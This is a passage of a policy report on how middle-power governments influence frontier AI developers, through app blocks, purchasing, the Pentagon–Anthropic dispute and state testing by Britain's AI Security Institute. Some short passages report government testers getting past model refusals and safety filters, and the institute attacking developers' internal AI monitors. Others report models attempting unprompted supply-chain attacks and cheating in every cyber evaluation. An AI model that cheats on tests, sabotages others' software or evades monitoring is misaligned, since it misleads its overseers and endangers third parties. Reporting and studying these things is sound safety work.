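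The two blocks probably sped up X's response, but they were not the only cause. X already faced a deadline from Britain, where Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and it had put the limits in place before it met with Malaysian officials. Malaysia lifted its restriction after 12 days because, in the regulator's words, X had "confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented" (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)).

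Indonesia blocked Grok for 22 days and got a written commitment from X. Judging by VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*, much of it seems to have described what X had already done. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes a communications ministry official calling the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision".

Regulators in the larger markets have taken longer and asked harder questions. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new limits but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI, which built the model, was outside its jurisdiction for that investigation, so only the platform remained in the case. Ofcom then narrowed the inquiry to whether X protects people in Britain from illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*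 lists a provisional finding as a later step, if the evidence supports one.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The investigation had produced no outcome by 3 December 2026, and the Commission was under heavy American pressure to enforce the law less strictly. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs began to apply that week.

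Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A lawsuit accuses the company of lacking safeguards that are standard in the industry. If that is right, governments were pushing X to adopt safeguards its competitors already had, which is easier than making the whole industry more careful.

### Canada and OpenAI, 2026

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Employees reviewed the conversations and closed the account, but did not tell the police because they saw no sign of "credible and imminent planning". The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026) describes how Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the company's safety officials to Ottawa to explain.

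The summons was a minister's request, with no order or fine to enforce it. When the officials came on 24 February, the ministers were disappointed that they heard of no "concrete changes", and Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened new legislation (BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). Two days later, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, sent Solomon a letter of commitments.

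Only one of the commitments, a direct point of contact for Canadian police, was specific to Canada, and the ministers had asked for it. O'Leary (2026) also promised more local helplines for users in distress wherever OpenAI knows their location, and better detection of banned users who open new accounts. The killer had opened a second account after being banned, and OpenAI found it only after the police released the killer's name. The company would also periodically review the threshold at which its system flags violent conversations. She gave no figure for the threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had changed.

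Canada probably did not cause the most important change. OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for reporting accounts to the police, so that a user no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before staff may report the account. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the killer. But O'Leary wrote that this work had begun "several months ago", before the shooting. Global News asked the company exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer.

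Solomon then spoke to Altman and announced that OpenAI would review old flagged cases and report any that met the new standard. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a company spokesperson described the call but did not confirm this concession to Canada.

This case is more relevant to frontier safety than the other three. A review team that is quicker to call the police about a planned shooting may also be quicker to report someone trying to make a pathogen. But police will receive more private conversations, some of them from people who never meant any harm.

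### The cases side by side

| | Legal basis | Days until settlement | Main change | Reach | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | EU data-protection law | 29 | Privacy notice, objection tools, age question | Partly worldwide | Other EU data authorities |
| Italy, DeepSeek (privacy) | EU data-protection law | None reached | App withdrawn | Italy | Little needed, since DeepSeek chose to leave |
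| Italy, DeepSeek (consumer) | Italian consumer law | 258 | Italian warnings; promise of fewer errors | Italy; the promise is worldwide | Competition to be accurate |
| Malaysia, Grok | Regulator's power over online services | 12 | Confirmation of X's image limits | Mostly worldwide | Britain, the EU, the press |
| Indonesia, Grok | Ministry's power over online services | 22 | Written commitment from X | Mostly worldwide | Britain, the EU, the press |
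| Canada, OpenAI | None; threat of a new law | 2 from the meeting | Police contact, detection of returning users | Mixed | The killings and the press |

The burden on the developer fits how quickly a state got an answer better than market size or legal power does. Every developer that settled could do so with little burden, and none of them postponed a launch, withheld a model or ran a new test for dangerous abilities. Market size doesn't predict the speed, since Malaysia has the smallest economy of the four and waited 12 days, while Italy needed most of a year to settle with DeepSeek. Legal power doesn't predict it either, since Canada had the weakest legal basis and the fastest reply.

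Six confrontations are too few to generalise from, and these became known because they made news. A ministry that writes to a developer and gets no reply has little reason to publicise it. Malaysia's notices to X are a rare example of failed pressure, and they are on record mainly because a block followed. Quiet successes, such as a company fixing a fault after a regulator phoned, would be missing too. So the cases can show what states have obtained, but not how often they try and fail.

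### Visible harms and hidden ones

A plausible explanation for these results is that states win when a harm is visible and falls on their own citizens, and lose when the risk is hidden or catastrophic. The cases support the first claim, but they don't test the second because all of them began with a visible harm. None shows a state pressing a developer over a risk such as help with biological weapons and being refused.

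They do allow a narrower comparison, because most of them also had a part that outsiders couldn't see. In the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Grok cases, the state got the part it could check on a screen. OpenAI put up its notices and age question within a month, but the dispute over whether it could lawfully train on Italians' data lasted three years and ended without an answer. Anyone can check DeepSeek's Italian warning in a minute, but nobody outside the company can tell whether its training changed because of AGCM. Grok's editing limit took days, but how X assessed the risk beforehand was still an open question in December.

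The closest case to one about catastrophic risk is the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks by their AI agents. It was still at the questioning stage in late November, although the Commission represents a far larger market than any of these four states. That fits the hypothesis, but it is one case, and the Commission's powers were less than four months old.

Tumbler Ridge complicates the distinction. Only OpenAI could see the danger until people died, and then it became the most visible harm of all. Ministers could make demands only once the failure was public. If pressure on biological or cyber risks works the same way, a state will have the most influence just after a disaster.

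### Blocking a product that the country needs

The other hypothesis is that a block works only where the state can do without the product. All three blocked products were easy to give up. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and few firms had built their work around it. DeepSeek and Grok both had several competitors, and Malaysia restricted Grok without closing the rest of X, so people could still use X to talk to one another.

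Italy's ban on DeepSeek changed little, even though Italy could easily manage without the product, because DeepSeek didn't need the Italian market. A block works only if the developer wants to come back. X and OpenAI did, and each accepted conditions within a month.

Canada is the closest case to a test with a product that people depend on. AI use is widespread there, and much of it presumably goes through ChatGPT. The justice minister threatened a new law. For a country that would miss the product, this is a more believable threat than a block, because a law can set duties while leaving the service running.

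A state that depends on a model could block only the consumer app and leave business access open. Its hospitals and factories would keep their access, but the developer would lose less money than under a full block. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its money from businesses, so a country that blocked only the Claude app would leave most of the company's income there untouched.

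## Government purchasing

Blocking only a consumer app doesn't affect a developer's business income, but a government controls a little of that income directly because its ministries, hospitals and armed forces buy AI. Officials can set conditions on these purchases without a new law by writing them into the contract, and they can buy from another supplier if the first one refuses.

### How much governments spend

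Few governments publish what they spend on frontier AI, and there seems to be no total for the countries outside the United States and China. The nearest official figure covers everything EU public authorities buy, which is about €2 trillion of goods, services and building work a year, or 13.6% of the EU's GDP, according to Brookings.

Britain has a little over half a million civil servants, and a basic business seat for each of them, at $20 a month, would cost about $130 million a year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October 2026. If Anthropic received the whole British order, it would equal less than 0.2% of those sales, or about 1.6% at $200 a month per person.

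The EU as a whole could matter more. If its public authorities spent 0.1% of their purchasing budgets on one developer, that developer would receive about $2.3 billion a year, equal to 3% of Anthropic's current sales. At 1%, the amount would be more than a quarter of those sales. But those budgets belong to thousands of separate authorities, most of which buy things like road repairs and hospital beds.

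Even the Pentagon was a small customer at first. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The agreement accounted for at most about 2% of Anthropic's sales that year.

### Memoranda and country partnerships

Many of the deals governments announce with developers are agreements to cooperate rather than purchases. Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. In each, the company agreed to explore uses of its models in Britain and to work with the government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's memorandum includes a programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Britain offered the companies cooperation and a possible way into the public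 sector, and offered to discuss data centres with OpenAI.

None of the three is legally binding. If OpenAI shared less information than Britain had hoped, ministers could complain or buy from a competitor, but they would have no contract to enforce.

OpenAI's partnerships with other countries have been more about buildings and chips. The first, in the United Arab Emirates, focuses on a very large group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. In South Korea, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the science ministry at about the same time as preliminary deals with Samsung and SK, which make the memory chips that AI data centres need. In both countries, the local side had something OpenAI badly wanted and mainly got investment and computing capacity in return.

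In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht judges most of these partnerships too limited to supply a whole economy. He proposes broader framework agreements, in which a government buys AI for itself and negotiates guarantees for its private firms. The agreements should protect the country against a supplier that raises prices or offers a weaker model next year, diverts scarce computing to other customers, or cuts the country off, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026. He recommends guarding against these risks with computing from several places, some secure data centres at home, software that lets customers switch models, and a less capable allied developer to fall back on.

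All of these terms are about supply, which fits Leicht's view that middle powers should leave AI development alone. They also suggest a difficulty for anyone who disagrees with him. A government has only so many concessions to trade, and it may have to choose between guaranteed access in a crisis and better testing. A finance minister facing that choice will probably pick access, because it benefits the country's own voters, while better testing benefits everyone in the world.

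### What a contract could require

Suppose a government did put safety first. Four kinds of clause would do most of the work:

| Clause | What the buyer gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of testing | Results for the exact version on offer, before it pays | The developer may simply hand over results it already has |
| Audit rights | A check by its own staff or outside specialists | Auditors see the finished product, and seldom the training or unreleased models |
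| Notice of incidents | A warning within a fixed number of hours | The developer can report only what it can see |
| Termination | A way out if the developer breaks the other terms | Useful only if the buyer has somewhere to go |

A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI in March 2025. The clauses turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into contract terms on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, security and audits. A lighter version covers less risky systems. Both are voluntary, and there is little public evidence of how often buyers use them. Japan's purchasing guideline also sets requirements for suppliers.

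Both are aimed at whoever sells the finished system. When a city buys software for handling benefit claims, the seller may be a local firm that built its product on Claude or ChatGPT. That firm can promise an audit of its own software, but it can't promise an audit of Anthropic's training methods unless Anthropic has given it the right to one. The problem is common because Amazon, Google and other distributors handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales.

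The court record in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon describes in unusual detail how a government contract for a frontier model works. Cloud companies and the department tested new Claude models before the military used them, and Anthropic's part was to answer questions. So a government with enough experts can insist on testing before it buys. Once a model was running on the military's systems, Anthropic could not alter it, switch it off or read what people typed into it. The limits Anthropic placed on military use were, in the court's words, "purely contractual".

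The same arrangement would also cause a problem for a ministry that wants notice of incidents. If the ministry keeps the model on its own secure computers, the developer can't watch for misuse or malfunction there, so it can't report either. If the ministry lets the developer monitor the model, it gets warnings but lets an American company see its work. Defence and intelligence agencies will usually prefer secrecy, though a school system might not.

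Buyers may also be too rushed to bargain. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, says many armed forces are under pressure to buy and deploy AI faster, and that states are trying different ways to make sure it is lawful, safe and reliable. In civilian purchasing, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026 that would make public bodies consider more than price. It is still a proposal, and Brookings doubts that the current draft would change much of what they buy.

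### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest known test of a buyer's power over a frontier AI developer involves the US government, which wanted fewer safeguards. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar language in all its AI contracts.

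Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply-chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the label treats a company as a danger to national security and the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

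The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Anthropic had already called such a label unprecedented for an American company, since the government had historically reserved it for adversaries.

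Two courts then ruled differently on two versions of the label, which rest on different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, but added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a Washington appeals court upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing some military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

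#### What it cost

Federal agencies cut Anthropic off within days. One business partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with it. The company told Judge Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

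Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was saying the label had already cost it billions. This claim is hard to check because Judge Lin had suspended the measures she was reviewing within a month, and Anthropic's sales more than doubled between the first and second quarters, so rapid growth could have hidden a large loss. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company still took the threat seriously enough to list the Pentagon among the risks to investors in its October filing.

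The department was burdened too, because replacing Claude took months. In June, its technology chief said it had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 4 March, the day the letter arrived, the same official was still emailing Amodei about a contract, writing that "we are very close here". In April, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports that the court cites.

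#### What a smaller buyer can learn from it

Losing the Pentagon's own contract would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. The greater threat was the order to other companies to stop dealing with it. Judge Lin treated the measures as an exercise of sovereign power that went beyond a customer's power to choose its suppliers. A Canadian defence minister could cancel a Canadian contract but could not tell Boeing to stop using Claude. If the United States government could not get Anthropic to drop two clauses even with these powers, a middle power should not expect much from threatening to take its business elsewhere.

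The Pentagon still got much of what it wanted from other developers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included some safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a message to his staff as "safety theater". A buyer doesn't have to persuade every developer if one will accept its terms. This ought to work for a government that wants more testing too, but less well, because extra tests take time and computing. Permitting another use takes almost no resources, though it can hurt a developer's reputation and perhaps drive away some of its staff.

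Anthropic's refusal also shows that the bargaining model used earlier is limited because it counts only money. On the profit figures alone, the company probably should have given in. Anthropic told the government that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company that turns down a customer for such reasons might also agree to an unprofitable safety request. But the buyer would then be relying on the developer's convictions, and would have to find out which developers have them.

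The two limits were terms for a single customer, so the dispute would have produced only a local change whoever won. It is still worrying for claim B, because the argument that public buyers will make AI safer assumes that they will ask for safety. Some will, such as a health ministry, which has good reason to want a model that makes fewer mistakes. But a defence ministry, which usually has the most money in government for new technology, may see a developer's safeguards as what is most likely to fail it in a war, as the appeals court's majority did.

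### Buying together

The usual remedy for a small order is to buy jointly with other countries. Under a plan by McDonald and colleagues, published by RUSI, Britain and Canada would share purchasing, standards and ways of checking that suppliers meet them, then invite allies in Europe and Asia to join. The two countries would also try out military AI at joint test sites and use the results to decide what to buy. This testing is the most promising part for safety, because a supplier that failed would lose two customers. But the plan mainly aims to get AI into use quickly, and it does not specify what the two governments should demand of a frontier developer. Its early example of cooperation is a small AI alignment research project that includes Anthropic as a partner.

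The Brookings proposal is more demanding. Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as telecommunications, defence and robotics for a set number of years, and open their tenders to each other's companies. The proposal is modelled on Airbus, which had binding orders from customers and a single company responsible for delivery. It cites as a warning Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

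This would mostly build up alternatives to American and Chinese suppliers. It would pressure frontier developers only indirectly, by giving governments other suppliers to choose from, and mainly in industrial uses, where Brookings thinks American companies are less entrenched. International rules on government purchasing also limit how far members can favour their own firms, so Brookings wants them to rely heavily on exceptions for national security. A safety clause is easier to defend than a preference for local suppliers, because it can apply to every bidder equally.

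The harder problem is that a developer can offer each member an incentive to leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Britain and Canada agree to buy only from a developer that opens its testing to their auditors. Opening its testing would cost the developer $60 million a year, and it will do so only if both countries hold out. Each country values the access at $30 million a year. The developer offers either country a package of discounts and a new research centre worth $40 million to sign an ordinary contract instead. If both sign, the developer no longer needs to win either over, and each gets only $10 million in discounts.

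| Gain per year ($ million) | Britain holds out | Britain signs |
|---|---|---|
| Canada holds out | 30 each | Canada 0, Britain 40 |
| Canada signs | Canada 40, Britain 0 | 10 each |

Canada is $10 million better off signing, whatever Britain does, and the same is true for Britain. So both sign, and each ends up with $10 million instead of the $30 million it would have had if neither had signed. The developer pays $20 million and changes nothing about its testing.

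A penalty of more than $10 million for leaving would reverse the result, because each country would then do better by holding out whatever the other did. The Brookings plan has a similar penalty, since members who stop contributing lose access to shared computing, models and contracts. But it lets members keep their own partnerships with American and Chinese firms, as long as they don't divert shared assets or endanger the group's security. A member could therefore normally make a separate deal with OpenAI. That makes sense for a plan about industrial strength, but it would defeat one about safety clauses.

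Governments have so far mostly acted alone. Britain negotiated its three memoranda by itself, even though its technology secretary said in April 2026 that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* offers middle powers four strategies, including sharing sovereignty with other countries and aligning with one of the two AI superpowers. A government that aligns with a superpower has a reason to turn down a joint boycott.

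Washington may discourage its allies from buying AI as a group. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. It says that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. The likely target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a buyers' club of allies.

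The Pentagon dispute suggests that a buyers' club would need an authority that can give orders to all its members. When Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, the Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and several others began removing it within a week, without bargaining over who would go first. The EU can do something similar with a regulation, though passing one takes years. No one could give such an order to both Britain and Canada.

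## Standards and state testing of models

Countries that buy AI together have to trust each other not to sign separate deals, but a government can do two things about safety without waiting for anyone else. It can send engineers to help write the documents that companies follow to show they work carefully, and it can learn to test models itself and ask developers for access to them. People call both the documents and the testing methods "standards", although they have little in common.

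### Documents from standards bodies

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it. The committee's members are national standards bodies such as Britain's BSI, and each participating country has one vote, however much AI its people use. Company employees do much of the drafting, so a country that wants influence mainly needs engineers who have time to attend the meetings.

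ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to make particular people responsible, assess risks, keep records and correct its mistakes, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. The standard sets no test that a model must pass and no level of ability at which a company must stop. Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Claude models got into the systems of three companies during security tests. This doesn't show that the auditors missed anything, because they check procedures rather than models.

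Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a separate set of standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. These will carry more legal weight, because a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the Act, while signing the code of practice creates no such presumption. The standards deal with high-risk uses, and they are late. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025, and the lack of finished standards was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026. None covers the largest models, so neither set of documents yet addresses whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

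### How Britain's institute gets access

The main case for testing methods is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023. By the end of 2025, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its subjects include hacking, chemistry and biology, attempts to get past safeguards, and whether a model would sabotage safety research. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm.

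No British law requires developers to submit models for testing. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, sometimes under non-binding memoranda they have signed with the government. They have given it considerable access. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

Two parts of this access are not on sale to any customer. The first is a copy of the model with its safeguards switched off. An ordinary chatbot will usually refuse to help a criminal with a break-in, so a tester who wants to know what would happen if the criminal got round the refusal needs a copy that doesn't refuse, which only the developer can supply. The second is a view inside the company. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute described how it had attacked the systems that frontier companies use to monitor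 AI on their own premises. Britain had this access by invitation, but the EU may not be able to demand it, because lawyers still dispute whether its AI Act covers a model before it goes on sale.

### What the tests found in 2026

The institute measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, the AI Security Institute reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

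The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted weakness for the model to find. The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

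| Range | Model | Full break-ins | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 steps (average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps (average) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 (median) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 (median) |

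The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models had built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards were also off, so the result does not mean that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

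Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000. What few governments could have supplied was the five months of expert work beforehand.

That work goes out of date quickly. The institute measures hacking tasks by the time a human expert would need, and tracks the longest task that a model completes in four tries out of five. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the first rate the length nearly triples in a year, and at the second it grows nearly sixfold. By the second estimate, it more than doubled while the institute was building Zero Energy. A standards committee that takes three years to agree on a text could not keep a test like this current.

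State testing also helps show whether adopter states have alternatives to closed frontier models. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This suggests that closed models' lead was shrinking, at least in hacking, though the institute warned that open models might not match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A state can test open models without a developer's permission because anyone can download them.

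Some findings concern what models do without being asked. In October the British institute followed up an incident in its own tests, disclosed in the summer, and examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. In September it had reported that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A new institute that only ran a published test and recorded the score could therefore get a wrong result, and the test itself might cause damage. The British institute has had to tighten its own security and says it has more work to do.

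### What developers changed afterwards

The clearest cases date from September 2025, when the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each published accounts of the institute's voluntary work with the two companies on making their models harder to misuse. OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of the filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a general method of getting past its filters, and that it had restructured the safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness.

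These changes meet most of the criteria that the other cases in this report did not. They concerned biological weapons, and they reached users everywhere because the companies run the same filters worldwide. The companies might have made them anyway, since both employ people to attack their own safeguards and might have found the same flaws later. The American institute also deserves part of the credit for the changes at Anthropic. Even so, these cases are better evidence of a middle power changing a frontier developer's safeguards than anything obtained by blocking a chatbot.

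The December results are weaker evidence. The institute had four days in November to test GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI released the model days later. The results supported OpenAI's own rating of the model's hacking ability as "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had already stepped up testing of its safeguards for the Astra line because of its own evaluations. The outside check makes the company's rating more believable, but it doesn't seem to have changed the launch.

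The institute could not have stopped it either. Like almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined, the institute has no power to act on its findings.

So developers listen because they get free work from people who are good at finding faults, along with some outside credibility, whereas in the bargaining model a company complies to avoid losing a market. That explains why they fix a hole in a filter, which costs little and protects their reputation. If the institute advised OpenAI to wait three months, following the advice would be expensive, and the institute would have no more power than any other adviser to insist on it.

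### The other institutes

Britain's institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies whose founding members include the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods. Britain also signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May and a joint statement with Germany in June. After the Mythos test, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Reuters that many countries wanted to learn from the institute.

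Singapore has done much of the practical work on joint testing. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, it led the testing for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the cybersecurity testing. Singapore also led tests of how well models' safeguards work in ten languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, which is useful work that American companies have less reason to do well. Japan founded its AI safety institute in February 2024 and has published guides companies can use to evaluate their systems and test them with simulated attacks.

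Japan also led the G7's Hiroshima Process, a set of commitments for developers of the most advanced AI, agreed in 2023 when Japan chaired the group. Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in an OECD questionnaire on how they meet the commitments, with questions about testing, security and incidents. About twenty organisations had published answers by that April, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The answers let outsiders compare companies, but nobody checks them, and a company that doesn't reply faces no penalty.

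Schwab and colleagues cite a more hopeful view of such arrangements, which one writer calls "convergence through practice". In this view, voluntary promises turn into shared ways of assessing models, which customers come to expect and which eventually work much like regulation. That may happen with hacking tests, since banks and insurers have an interest in the results. It seems less likely for dangers that customers would not notice in the product.

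### Skill or use?

Heavy use of AI does not seem to earn a state this kind of access. The Emirates and Singapore both use AI heavily, but neither they nor France got early access to the Mythos models, if the Carnegie Endowment is right that Britain's institute was the only foreign body that did. Membership in the international network does not seem to depend on heavy use either, since it includes Japan, where a far smaller share of people use AI, and Kenya, which is far behind on connectivity.

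A developer has good reason to care more about a government's testing skill than about how many of its citizens use AI. Suppose two governments offer to help a company that is four days from a launch. In the first country, 70% of people use chatbots, but the ministry has no one who can attack a safeguard. In the second, only 20% use them, but the government employs fifty experts who can. Only the second government can tell the company something it doesn't already know before the launch.

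But Britain's skill would be hard to copy. The institute's staff include people who used to work at OpenAI and Google, and more people with that kind of experience live nearby because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, reviewed the design of Zero Energy. A 2024 agreement with the United States allows for joint tests and shared access to models. Britain also began early. Canada or the Netherlands might assemble something similar, though probably smaller, but they would need computing as well as people. The institute has found that giving an AI agent a bigger computing budget changes how capable it appears, so a tester with little money would tend to underestimate the danger.

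Using AI probably helps a little. A company has more reason to be friendly to a government whose people and ministries buy its products, and the British memoranda raised the prospect of public-sector work. Some research also requires users to observe. The institute has studied how people use chatbots for information about elections, and whether AI systems admit to being AI when real users ask. A country where few people used chatbots would have less of this evidence. But none of this explains why Anthropic would hand over an unreleased model for hacking tests.

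### Brokers between the great powers

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Ha-Chi Tran (2026) of the London School of Economics makes a larger claim for middle powers, starting from the fact that even developers can't fully explain why their models behave as they do. Methods meant to explain a model's answer may give contradictory results or pick out a pattern that has little to do with the question. In one well-known example, an image model labeled huskies as wolves because there was snow in the picture.

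Governments therefore have to rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and reports. Tran compares this with medicines, which regulators approve after trials without always knowing exactly how they work. This gives authority to whoever runs the checks. The United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI, so a technically capable country with ties to both could certify systems and translate between their rules. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and describes three.

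**South Korea** delays. It makes over 60% of the world's memory chips and depends on the United States for security, but in 2024 more than half of its chip exports went to China. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers.

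Singapore works with each side on particular subjects. Undersea cables and data centres make it a hub for the region's data. Its 2019 Model AI Governance Framework combines the OECD's principles, ISO's technical standards and regional data rules, and industry groups have adopted it as a template.

India tries to change the focus of the discussion. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved attention from security towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds the same language in later negotiations.

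The argument is good, but the cases only partly fit it. South Korea won its waivers because of its chip factories, and nobody asked it to certify a model. India influenced the wording of declarations. Singapore comes closest, yet Tran gives no instance of Washington or Beijing accepting a Singaporean check on the other's AI. Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start and doesn't claim a full causal theory. The attributes that make a swing state are research, a place in supply chains, control of infrastructure and a voice in international forums, and don't include high use of AI.

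A broker would need to be skilled enough to detect cheating and neutral enough for both sides to give it access. Britain has the skill, but it is a close American ally and tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the American institute, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse it. Singapore is better placed politically, but as far as the public record shows, it has not had the same access to unreleased models. The two could perhaps do the work together, but the superpowers would first have to want a broker.

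### The Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying to turn its technical reputation into an international agreement. On 29 November 2026 the institute's leaders wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs, and *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes their exchange. The institute, which has no power over developers, had evidently gained some influence over its own government.

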